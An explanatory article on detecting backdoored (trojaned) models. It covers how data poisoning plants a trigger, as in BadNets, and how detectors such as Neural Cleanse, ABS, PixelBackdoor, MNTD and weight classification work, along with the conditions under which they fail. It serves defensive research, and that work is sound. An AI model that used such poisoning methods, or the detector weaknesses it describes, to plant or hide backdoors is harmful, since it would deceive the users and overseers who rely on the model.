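# Reconstructing trojan triggers to detect backdoored models: the case for and against

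## What does a trojan detector have to decide?

A trojan, or backdoor, is hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. On all other inputs the model behaves as its user expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the trojan. A trojan detector has to decide whether a finished model contains such behaviour. Some detectors search for an input pattern that would trigger a trojan and judge the model by what they find. Others classify the model from measurements of its weights, internal activations or responses.

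### A sticker on a road sign

The usual illustration is a road-sign classifier that a small sticker can fool. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built one in *BadNets* (2017). They started with a network that finds signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop sign in each copy, relabelled those signs "speed limit", and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels, and in the altered copies only the yellow square accounts for the label. Researchers call this method data poisoning.

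The poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The one faint sign of the backdoor in the ordinary results was a drop in accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer who has only the poisoned network can't make that comparison. In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, the customer tests the delivered network on private validation images and accepts it if it meets the customer's minimum accuracy, which this network probably would.

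A slightly simpler attack makes the terms easier to define. Suppose the attacker relabels every sign that carries the sticker as "speed limit", whatever kind of sign it is, and the classifier learns to do the same. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, call this a single-target attack and describe it as the most common kind. The *trojan* is the association between sticker and label in the classifier's weights. The sticker is the *trigger*, and "speed limit" is the *target label* (or, for models that produce text, the target output). The *attack success rate* is the share of stickered signs that the classifier labels "speed limit". In symbols, it is the fraction of test images x for which f(A(x)) = t, where f is the classifier, A(x) is image x with the trigger added, and t is the target label.

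In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues ran an attack of this form on a classifier for 43 kinds of German road sign. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 image. The attack succeeded 97.4% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a model without the backdoor. Poisoned images made up between 10% and 20% of the training data in their attacks, which is a high proportion. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, cites successful attacks with 1% and, in one setting, 0.005%.

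A trojan differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that an attacker has computationally altered so that an untampered model misclassifies it. According to Wang and colleagues, a trojan trigger works on arbitrary images, while an adversarial alteration works only on the image for which it was computed, and only the trigger requires tampering with the model. The first difference doesn't always hold in practice, because some adversarial patterns also work on many images. Reese and colleagues concede that when a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, the patch may be either a trojan trigger or an adversarial pattern.

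### What the defender has to work with

The person checking a model for a trojan has usually paid someone else to train it or downloaded it from a public repository. This defender has the finished model and perhaps a few clean inputs with their correct labels, but no training data and no photographs of a stickered sign. The defender must classify the model as "clean" or "trojaned" without knowing whether any sticker exists.

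*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as a function h that takes a whole network f and returns 1 if f contains a trojan and 0 if it does not. In this version, which the paper calls the standard formulation, the detector's builder may use clean examples and learn from *reference models*, other networks whose status is already known. The builder may not use inputs that carry the trigger, since only the attacker knows the trigger.

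Trying every possible sticker is impractical. In the 32-by-32 images of the German road-sign classifier, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels can sit in 841 positions. If every pixel is either black or white, there are about 55 million combinations of pattern and position, and the defender would have to paste each one onto several images and run the model on all of them. With full colour, the number of combinations has more than a hundred digits. These counts also assume that the defender knows the size of the patch.

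Defenders also differ in their access to the model. Those with white-box access, such as someone who has downloaded the model file, can read the weights and compute how small changes to the input would change the output. Those with black-box access, such as customers of a company that sells predictions over the internet, can only send inputs and receive the predicted probabilities.

Two related tasks are easier in some respects than the model-level detection described so far. Xu and colleagues call them dataset-level and input-level detection. Dataset-level detection looks for doctored examples in the training data. It needs that data, which the customer of a finished model rarely has, and it finds nothing if the attacker altered the weights directly. Even a developer who has the data may be unable to inspect it. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of the programme behind the final report, describes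 the vast crowdsourced datasets used to train current models as impractical to secure or monitor.

Input-level detection works at run time and checks each incoming image for signs of a trigger. STRIP, for example, blends the incoming image with others and measures how uncertain the predictions become, on the assumption that a trigger will override whatever else is in the picture. A run-time filter has the advantage that the triggered input eventually passes through it, but by then the model is already in use, perhaps in a car approaching a stop sign. Model-level detection is supposed to give an answer before anyone deploys the model, so it has to work without seeing the triggered input. Detecting a trojan also does not remove it, and Reese and colleagues count complete removal as an unsolved problem.

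### Two ways to reach a verdict

Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion or reverse-engineering, means searching for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. For the road-sign classifier, the search would look for a small patch that turns signs of every kind into "speed limit", then for one that turns them all into "stop", and so on through the labels. If a tiny patch works for one label and no similarly small patch works for the rest, the defender has reason to suspect the model. The search also produces a candidate trigger and target label, which the defender can check by hand by pasting the patch onto clean photographs and seeing whether the model misbehaves. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as the more powerful of the two strategies that emerged from the programme, and the one that needs more computation.

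A feature-based detector turns the model into a list of numbers, such as statistics of the weights or the model's outputs on a fixed set of queries, and passes the list to a classifier that separates clean models from trojaned ones. When the numbers come from the parameters alone, the method is called weight analysis, and the defender does not have to run the model. The classifier typically learns the difference from reference models. Once trained, it takes little compute to classify a new model, but it gives the defender only a score, not a trigger to test. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis did best on smaller models for which reference sets were available.

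### Public test beds

To compare detectors, researchers need many models already known to be trojaned or clean. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020; the final report is dated 23 January 2026. The programme's evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, for tasks including image classification, language tasks and malware detection. They scored competing detectors on models they withheld from the teams.

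The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, with tracks for detecting trojans, predicting their target labels, locating their triggers and building trojans that escape detection. Its detection track used 3,000 image classifiers. Half were trojaned, and the organisers had trained these to resemble clean networks.

### From a score to a verdict

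Most detectors output a score rather than a yes or no. NIST's *Submission*, the instructions for TrojAI entrants, requires a detector to take one model file at a time, along with a few clean examples, and return the probability that the model is trojaned. If the detector runs out of time, NIST enters 0.5. To turn these probabilities into verdicts, someone must choose a threshold and call every model that scores above it trojaned.

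Suppose a detector has scored six models as follows.

| Model | Truth | Score | Cross-entropy penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | trojaned | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| B | trojaned | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| C | trojaned | 0.26 | 1.35 |
| D | clean | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| E | clean | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| F | clean | 0.10 | 0.11 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random trojaned model above a random clean one. The table holds nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. The trojaned model scores higher in all nine, so the AUROC is 1.0, the best possible. If model D had scored 0.27, it would have scored above model C, and the AUROC would have dropped to 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give 0.5 on average. The curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the threshold moves across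 the scale.

Someone who took the scores for probabilities would set the threshold at 0.5, and the detector would then pass all six models as clean. Any threshold between 0.20 and 0.26 would have separated them perfectly, but finding that gap required the "Truth" column. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show where to set the threshold. A defender with one unfamiliar model and a score of 0.24 can't tell whether the model is trojaned, and the gap may well lie elsewhere for models of a different architecture.

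Cross-entropy treats each score p as the probability that a model is trojaned. The penalty is −ln(p) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, and these penalties are averaged over all models, with lower values better. The detector in the table averages 0.72. A program that answered 0.5 every time would average ln 2, about 0.69, so the detector does worse than that program on cross-entropy despite its perfect AUROC.

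*TOP* (2021), a paper on a detector of the same name, gives TrojAI's performance goal as a cross-entropy of ln(2)/2, about 0.347. A detector would reach this by assigning a probability of 71% to the correct answer on every model. Both *TOP* and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) treat cross-entropy as the harder of the two tests, because it requires calibration (scores that match real frequencies) as well as correct ordering. *TOP* reports well-calibrated probabilities after training on just a few labelled models, so the extra requirement can be easy to meet, though someone still has to supply those models.

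TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main metric, then replaced it with AUROC. Reese and colleagues explain that the early detectors were often right at a threshold of 0.5 but poorly calibrated, and that teams were spending their time on calibration. Some clipped their scores away from 0 and 1 because a single confident mistake could ruin their average. A score of 0.99 on a clean model gives a loss of 4.6, and a score of exactly 1 gives an infinite loss. AUROC is probably the better choice for ranking detectors. But someone who has to accept or reject a particular model needs to know the false-alarm rate at a threshold fixed in advance, which AUROC doesn't provide.

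The share of a detector's alarms that are real also depends on the proportion of models that are trojaned, which is about half in both test beds. Suppose a detector catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which means its AUROC is at least 0.90. If half of the models are trojaned, 95% of its alarms are real, but if one in a thousand is trojaned, about 2% are. NIST's *Results*, the page that explains the TrojAI leaderboard, also cautions that the scores describe a detector's performance on one specific dataset and do not indicate its general quality.

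### Strong baselines

A score of 0.9 means little without knowing how an existing method would score on the same models. A *strong baseline* is a method that works without special preparation and that a new detector must beat before its claims count. For the detection track of the 2022 challenge, Mazeika and colleagues chose Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, which they describe as among the strongest and best-known detectors of the time. Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) and ABS reconstruct triggers, while MNTD (Xu and colleagues) is feature-based.

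MNTD fits the definition less well than the other two. To use it on a road-sign classifier, the defender must first collect or train clean and trojaned road-sign classifiers for it to learn from. Neural Cleanse needs the suspect model, some correctly labelled images and a graphics processor. This difference in preparation largely explains why reconstruction became the usual standard of comparison, even though the leading entrants in the challenge beat all three baselines by a wide margin.

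Beating a baseline is stronger evidence for a new detector when the test uses trojans the baseline was designed to find. For Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues designed, those are trojans with small triggers that send inputs of every class to one target label.

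## How does a detector reconstruct a trigger it has never seen?

The detector searches for the sticker by optimisation. It keeps the classifier's weights fixed, starts from an arbitrary sticker and changes it in small steps until the classifier gives almost all clean photographs one chosen label once the sticker is added to them. Wang and colleagues' method, Neural Cleanse, runs this search once for each label and compares the sizes of the resulting stickers.

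Size matters because a large enough sticker works for any label. A picture of a stop sign that covers the whole photograph would make a perfectly clean classifier answer "stop" every time. In a trojaned model, however, the smallest sticker that sends every image to the target label can't be larger than the attacker's own trigger, since that trigger already does the job. Write δ(i) for the size of the smallest change that sends images of every class to label i, t for the target label and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. Wang and colleagues expect that

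δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i.

If the trigger works on every image, δ(t) is at most |T| by definition. The method also assumes that |T| is far below the values of δ for the other labels. Attackers have a reason to keep triggers small, since a large one is easier to notice, but they don't have to.

### The sticker as two arrays of numbers

Neural Cleanse describes a sticker by a pattern p and a mask m. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the photograph there. For the pixel in row i and column j, and colour channel c, the stamped image is

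A(x, m, p)[i, j, c] = (1 − m[i, j]) · x[i, j, c] + m[i, j] · p[i, j, c].

Where the mask is 0, the photograph is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern covers it completely. The white 4-by-4-pixel square on the German road signs corresponds to a mask with sixteen ones and zeros everywhere else. A mask value of 0.3 doesn't correspond to an ordinary sticker, but fractional values let the program compute how the classifier's output would change if the sticker covered a pixel slightly more or less. If the mask could hold only zeros and ones, the detector would have to go back to trying patches one at a time.

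For each candidate label t, Neural Cleanse then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, p))) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. Here ℓ is the cross-entropy penalty again, now applied to the probability that the classifier f gives to label t, so it falls as the classifier grows surer of t. The size of the sticker, |m|, is the sum of all the mask values. The weight λ sets how much misclassification the search will give up for a smaller sticker. Wang and colleagues adjust λ as the search runs so that the sticker keeps converting more than 99% of the clean images, and within that limit the mask shrinks as far as the optimiser can take it.

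At each step, the program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the total would change with each entry of the mask and the pattern. It then moves all the entries slightly in the direction that lowers the total. This requires white-box access to the model. The clean images do not have to come from the training data. Wang and colleagues used training images in their main experiments and got similar results with test images.

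### Which mask is suspiciously small?

The detector searches for one mask per label, then checks whether any mask is abnormally small. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and the searches produce masks of the sizes below.

| Label | Mask size | Distance from the median (96) | Anomaly index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 101 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 88 | 8 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 110 | 14 | 1.72 |
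| 5 | 97 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 19 | 77 | 9.44 |
| 7 | 105 | 9 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 95 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 99 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 90 | 6 | 0.74 |

The median size is 96. The median of the distances in the third column is 5.5, and statisticians call this figure the median absolute deviation. Neural Cleanse multiplies it by 1.4826, which gives 8.15. The multiplier makes the result comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Dividing each distance by 8.15 gives the anomaly index:

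index(i) = |size(i) − median| / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation).

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Label 6 has an index of 9.4, far above the threshold, so the detector classifies the model as trojaned and identifies label 6 as the target.

The detector flags only labels with unusually small masks because a trojan makes its target label easier to reach. If label 4 had needed a mask of 130 instead of 110, its index would have been 4.2, also well over 2, but an unusually large mask means only that the classifier is hard to push towards that label.

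Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation, which a trojaned label distorts. Suppose the attacker had also planted a trigger for label 3, and its mask came out at 21. The mean would fall to 82.9 and the standard deviation would rise to 33.7. Labels 6 and 3 would then be only 1.9 and 1.8 standard deviations below the mean, so the model would pass. The median and the median absolute deviation would stay at 96 and 5.5, and both labels would have an index above 9. The test assumes that the attacker left most labels alone.

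Wang and colleagues tried the method on six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. The team had used data poisoning to plant a white-square trigger in four of the trojaned models. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, in which the attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The highest index was above 3 in every trojaned model and below 2 in every clean one. But twelve models is a small sample, and the method identified trojaned models more accurately than it identified target labels. In a trojaned face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 other labels along with the true target.

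Assuming that trigger sizes are normally distributed, Wang and colleagues put the probability that a label with an index above 2 is an outlier at more than 95%. Even if that assumption held, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall below the lower cutoff by chance. A clean classifier with ten labels would then have about a one-in-five chance of falsely flagging at least one, and one with 1,283 labels would falsely flag 29 on average. The trojaned face model had a similar number of flagged labels, 23, but its clean version had none, so the normal distribution evidently describes the sizes badly. The threshold of 2 is best treated as a rule of thumb.

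### When the search settles on the wrong pattern

A gradient-based search stops when no small change improves the result, even if a better result exists elsewhere. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a classifier for small photographs of animals and vehicles, trojaned to label any image containing a yellow rectangle "airplane". Neural Cleanse, run on that label, found something close to the rectangle about 60% of the time and a wing-like pattern the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. Wings are a legitimate feature of aeroplanes, and the wing-like pattern is about as large as the patterns for other labels, so it doesn't stand out in the outlier test.

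The number of clean images also matters, because a pattern that changes the model's prediction on ten images may work only on those ten. Liu and colleagues report that, with triggers covering 6% of the image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of trojaned models on this dataset when they gave it all 50,000 training images, and 20% when they gave it one image per label. On one architecture, the method found every trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none with larger triggers.

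Those measurements come from the developers of a rival method, and the 6% triggers they used for most of their comparison are in the size range where Neural Cleanse begins to fail. But Wang and colleagues detected two models whose triggers covered 7% of the image. In both, the search found substitutes much smaller than the planted triggers. The outlier test therefore depends on the size of the smallest pattern that activates the trojan, which can be a fraction of the size of the attacker's trigger.

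One remedy is to search several times and penalise repeated answers. TopoTrigger, a TrojAI entry that Reese and colleagues describe, does this and also penalises scattered patterns, since a real sticker is usually in one piece. It replaces the outlier test with a trained classifier that evaluates each candidate by its shape, colour and success at changing labels. But this classifier has to learn from reference models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number. Neural Cleanse needs no reference models, which is one of its main conveniences.

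### ABS: start from a neuron

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, narrows the search for a trigger by first examining the network's neurons. These are simple units arranged in layers, and each outputs a number called its activation. Liu and colleagues reason that a trigger which overrides everything else in an image must work through some neuron that strongly drives the target label. So ABS runs a clean image through the network, then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in its layer at their original values, and records how the output for each label changes.

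In an example from Liu and colleagues, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary image. As ABS raises the activation, the output for "car" stays low until the activation approaches 70, then jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and overtakes the output for "airplane". A neighbouring neuron shows no such peak. If the peak appears for images of every class, the neuron becomes a candidate. One clean image per label is enough for this test, because a trojan that works on any image should produce the same peak whatever image ABS starts from.

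Neurons that represent ordinary features can also produce peaks, so ABS filters them out. It first scores a neuron's effect on a label by the smallest rise across all the images, which removes neurons that matter only for some of them. It then subtracts the runner-up label's score from the leading label's, because a neuron that raises two labels equally probably represents a feature the two classes share. Calculating these curves exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of layers, so ABS samples points along them, more densely where the curve bends.

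ABS then reconstructs a trigger for each of the ten best candidates. The stamped image has the same form as in Neural Cleanse, but the loss rewards a high activation of the candidate neuron and penalises both changes in the layer's other neurons and the size of the mask. This combination is usually impossible for a neuron without a trojan, because any change to the image that activates it also affects other neurons in the layer. The activation of a neuron with a trojan can change more independently. ABS then stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images that it held back from the search and measures how many of them change to the target label.

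Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 trojaned and 144 clean models, far more than Wang and colleagues used, and claim a detection rate above 90% in most settings with one image per label. On trojaned models, the reconstructed triggers had success rates of 77% to 100%, and most reached 100%. On clean models the highest rate was 80%, for two architectures trained on the animal-and-vehicle dataset, although most clean models scored well below that. No single cutoff separates the two groups, because any cutoff high enough to clear the clean models at 80% would miss the trojaned model at 77%. ABS instead compares the candidate's success rate with those of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model to classify the model. On the animal-and-vehicle dataset, one image per label gives only ten images, so a single image shifts the success rate by at least ten percentage points.

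ABS avoids depending on sample size and trigger size by assuming more about the trojan. It assumes that a single neuron can raise the target label's score on its own, and that each target label has a single trigger that works on images of every class. Liu and colleagues state that more advanced attacks may violate these assumptions and make ABS ineffective. They add that extending ABS to groups of neurons would need little new code but would greatly enlarge the search.

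### PixelBackdoor: drop the mask

PixelBackdoor, introduced by Tao, Shen and colleagues in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, still searches over input patterns but represents them differently. The paper traces many of Neural Cleanse's failures to the product of mask and pattern. In the blending formula, a stamped pixel changes with the pattern at rate m and with the mask at rate p − x. The optimiser has to get both right together, because adjusting the colour does almost nothing where the mask is close to 0, and adjusting the mask does almost nothing where the colour matches the photograph.

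Neural Cleanse often produces a faint tint spread over much of the image. Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean classifier to find a pattern that turns planes into dogs. The pattern altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them only slightly, and converted 66% of the test images. The faint changes mattered, because the success rate dropped quickly once Tao and colleagues had removed all but about 150 of them. PixelBackdoor needed 39 pixels and converted 83% of the images.

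It has no mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two numbers, u for brightening and v for darkening, and the stamped value is

x + 255 · S(u) − 255 · S(v), where S(u) = ½(tanh(u) + 1),

cut off at the limits of the colour range. S is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at 0 when u is well below zero and nearly flat at 1 when u is well above. The optimiser can therefore settle comfortably at "no change" or "full change", and the slope in between lets it reverse an earlier choice. With a single curve running from full darkening to full brightening, "no change" would sit on the steepest part, where the search is unlikely to come to rest. In place of |m|, the loss contains a sum over all pixels of smoothed versions of S(u) and S(v), taking the largest of the three colour channels each time.

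Tao and colleagues report that PixelBackdoor outperformed Neural Cleanse on eight pairs of classes from ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs. Neural Cleanse's patterns altered more than 25,000 of about 50,000 pixels and converted 42% of unseen images to the target class on average. PixelBackdoor's patterns altered several hundred pixels, converted 62% and took less than half the time to find. They also survived slight rotation and rescaling better.

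All of these comparisons used clean models, though, so they measure how well each method searches, not whether it tells clean models from trojaned ones. To test detection, Tao and colleagues put their search into K-Arm, a scanner that saves time by concentrating on promising labels, and ran it on 300 TrojAI models. Accuracy rose by 2%, from about 90%. The contrast with the ImageNet figures is less surprising given that the anomaly index doesn't depend on scale. Dividing all ten mask sizes in the table above by 100 would leave label 6's index at 9.4. A better search helps the outlier test only if it shrinks the target label's pattern proportionally more than the others. That seems to happen with some trojans, such as one that slightly warps the image. Neural Cleanse missed it on four datasets, and PixelBackdoor found it on all four.

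### Why there is something to find

None of these searches would work if only the exact trigger activated the trojan. Following a gradient requires that a sticker slightly more like the trigger makes the target label slightly more likely. If the road-sign classifier responded only to one exact arrangement of sixteen white pixels, every other sticker would score equally badly, and the optimiser would have no gradient to follow.

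Ordinary poisoning doesn't teach a classifier to respond only to the exact trigger. In the training images, signs with the square sticker are labelled as speed-limit signs, but there are no correctly labelled signs with a grey square or a square missing a corner, so training doesn't penalise the classifier for responding to near misses. A range of patterns therefore activates the trojan, and the search needs to find only one of them. In the German road-sign model, Wang and colleagues reconstructed a patch with a mask size of 14.71, compared with 16 for the planted white square. Many of the patch's pixels were not white, but it still worked on more than 97.5% of images.

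The Purdue team in TrojAI studied the same property through the gradient. According to Reese and colleagues' summary, a trojaned model's output often changes slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which makes the trigger easier to find with a gradient-based search. An attacker can train the model to respond more sharply, but has to do so deliberately.

### How far is the trojaned task from the clean one?

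A team at Indiana University Bloomington asked what makes a trojan detectable in principle, by any method. Their analysis appears in the TrojAI report and, in an earlier version, in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They describe a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and outputs, which captures how often each image occurs and which label it should get. The distance d between the clean model's task and the trojaned model's task runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. If a perfect judge sees a single pair, drawn from either task with equal chance, and guesses which task it came from, the judge is right with probability (1 + d)/2.

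Let B be the set of inputs that the trojaned model sends to the target label once the trigger is on them, and A(B) the same inputs with the trigger added. The analysis bounds the distance by

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B).

Pr(B) is the share of ordinary inputs on which the trigger would work. If a sticker affects every kind of road sign, Pr(B) is close to 1. If it affects only stop signs, Pr(B) is the fraction of signs in traffic that are stop signs. Both limits are proportional to Pr(B), so a trojan that works on more inputs lies further from the clean task.

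The factor β measures how common triggered inputs are in the trojaned task relative to how common their untouched originals are in ordinary data. It rises with the proportion of poisoned images in training. Attackers want it low, but if it is too low, the model doesn't learn the trojan.

The ratio κ measures how rare the trigger is in ordinary life. It is the probability of the original inputs divided by the probability of the same inputs with the trigger on them. An odd yellow square has a higher κ than a smudge of dirt. A higher κ raises the lower limit, because triggered images then stand out more from ordinary data.

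Δ measures how differently the trojaned and clean models respond to the triggered inputs. It is high when the trojaned model confidently predicts "speed limit" where a clean one predicts "stop", and lower when both are unsure. Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β · Pr(B) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The bound holds when κβ is at least 1, that is, when triggered inputs are at least as common in the trojaned task as in ordinary data.

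If β is 0.1, κ is 400 and the sticker works on 90% of signs, the distance lies between 0.080 and 0.083 whatever the value of Δ, and the perfect judge would be right about 54% of the time. If the sticker works on only 10% of signs, the distance falls to about 0.01 and the judge does barely better than chance. For rare triggers, the distance therefore depends far more on reach and poisoning rate than on the difference in outputs.

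Reese and colleagues explain that a trojan which also responds to slight variations of its trigger has a larger set B, and hence a larger Pr(B). They extend the analysis to imperfect trojans that change the model's answers on some inputs without any trigger, which raises β. For both reasons, a sloppy trojan is further from the clean task than a precise one.

The bound doesn't guarantee that a search will find anything. The imaginary judge sees samples from the trojaned task, including triggered images, and the defender has none of these. The defender also can't get β from the model, because a classifier outputs the probability of labels given an image, not the probability of images. The evidence linking distance to practical detection is mainly experimental. Tang and colleagues ran six detectors against six attacks, including their own, on four datasets, and report that detection became harder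 as the distance shrank.

### A working trigger that is not the original

A whole region of patterns activates the trojan, so a search seldom returns the one the attacker planted. Wang and colleagues compared the returned pattern with the planted one in all six of their trojaned models.

| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed mask | Same place in the image? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
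| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.00 | yes |
| German road signs | 16 | 14.71 | yes |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.79 | yes |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.11 | yes |
| Faces, neuron-targeted square | 3,481 | 311.24 | no |
| Faces, neuron-targeted watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | no |

Every reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the weakest original. This is unsurprising, because the search optimises for success, while the attacker chose the white square arbitrarily. The size penalty removes any pixel the trojan doesn't need. In the last two models, the reconstructions look nothing like the planted square and watermark. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack aimed at particular neurons also affects others, so a wider range of patterns can activate the trojan.

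The location of a reconstructed trigger can also fail to show where the original was. ABS reconstructed some triggers in a different part of the image from the originals. Liu and colleagues found that those trojans worked anywhere in the image, so each reconstruction's position depended only on where the search started.

A defender who scans incoming photographs for the reconstructed patch could therefore miss the attacker's sticker. Wang and colleagues proposed monitoring the network's neurons instead. They picked the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the trojan and measured their average activation. In the road-sign model, it was 43 on clean images, 270 on images with the reconstructed trigger and 304 on images with the original. In the model with the neuron-targeted square, the averages were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the reconstruction excited these neurons less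 than half as strongly as the original trigger.

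## How do feature-based detectors work, and what do they need?

Feature-based detectors differ mainly in what they measure, which can be the model's outputs, its weights or the activity of its neurons.

### MNTD: learning which inputs to try

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) scores a suspect classifier from its outputs. The defender runs the classifier on ten fixed inputs, called queries, and joins the ten sets of predicted probabilities into one list, which has 100 numbers if the classifier has ten labels. A small neural network, the meta-classifier, turns this list into a score.

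To train the meta-classifier, Xu and colleagues made their own reference models, 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned. They gave each trojaned model a random trigger. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x),

where the mask m and the random pattern t work as in Neural Cleanse, though m holds only zeros and ones, and α is the trigger's transparency. A small mask gives a sticker. A mask over the whole image, with α near 0.9, gives a faint film of noise. Xu and colleagues also chose the target label at random, along with the share of poisoned training images, between 5% and 50%.

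The queries start as random noise. Trojaned and clean models give similar outputs on most inputs, so Xu and colleagues train the queries together with the meta-classifier. At each step, the program computes how changing each pixel of each query would affect the meta-classifier's error, then adjusts the pixels and the meta-classifier's weights to reduce that error. This calculation uses the weights of the reference models, which the defender has. The suspect model only has to return probabilities, so MNTD works with black-box access to it.

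The reference models can be much worse at their task than the suspect model. On the animal-and-vehicle dataset, Xu and colleagues gave the defender 2% of the training images and the attacker 50%. The clean reference models reached 39% accuracy and the clean suspect models 61%, but MNTD still had an AUROC of 0.92 for sticker triggers and 0.95 for blended ones. Its average AUROC was 0.97 over nine combinations of dataset and attack, with datasets that included speech, electricity readings and film reviews.

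Having trojaned reference models matters more than how accurate they are. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of their detector on clean models alone. This version flags any suspect model that looks unusual. It did very well on the electricity data, but no better than chance on two of the nine combinations.

Training the 4,096 reference models for handwritten digits took about 14 hours on one graphics card. MNTD then checked a suspect model in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so it saves time only if the defender has more than about 860 digit classifiers to check. A defender can reduce that number by training fewer reference models and accepting a lower score.

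### Linear weight classification

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* tested whether trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI have larger weights than clean ones, as they might because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. It measured the Frobenius norm of each layer, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. A classifier that received each layer's norm separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights carry some information about the trojan.

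Linear weight classification treats every weight as a possible clue instead of relying on that intuition. The defender collects clean and trojaned models with the same architecture and flattens each into one list of numbers. If all the models were fine-tuned from the same public model, the defender subtracts that model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. The defender then divides each tensor, the array of weights for one part of a layer, by its standard deviation.

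Subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount, so it can't affect whether a linear boundary separates the two groups. It helps when combined with the scaling, probably because the scaling then removes differences in how far each model moved during fine-tuning.

The list may still hold tens of millions of numbers, far too many to fit reliably with a few dozen models. The defender first trains a separate classifier on each tensor and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out models. This prevents a huge tensor from crowding out a small, informative one. Within those 25, the defender scores each weight by |AUROC − 0.5|, using the weight's value alone as the detector, and keeps the best 1,000. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, since the final classifier can give it a negative coefficient. That classifier is a logistic regression:

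probability of a trojan = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b)),

where z holds the 1,000 selected values, and w and b are the coefficients it learns.

With so many weights to choose from, some will separate the clean reference models from the trojaned ones by chance. Suppose there are 25 clean and 25 trojaned reference models, and ten million independent, uninformative weights. The best of those weights would have an AUROC of about 0.9. Testing on held-out models guards against this, but only if there are enough of them. The paper finds that the method generally needs about 50 reference models per architecture. One TrojAI language round had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly.

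Skipping subtraction of the public model lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.90 in an object-detection round and from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round. Skipping tensor selection lowered the question-answering AUROC to 0.91. In one round with game-playing agents, every variant scored at least 0.99, so some trojans are easy to find in the weights regardless of preparation.

### The same trojan in different places

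Comparing weights position by position is unreliable because the same position often plays different roles in different models. For example, a tiny network might compute 3 · r(2x) + 5 · r(−x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. Its two hidden units have incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. Swapping the units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 2 and the outgoing weights to 5 and 3. The network still computes the same function, but every position in the flattened list of weights holds a different number.

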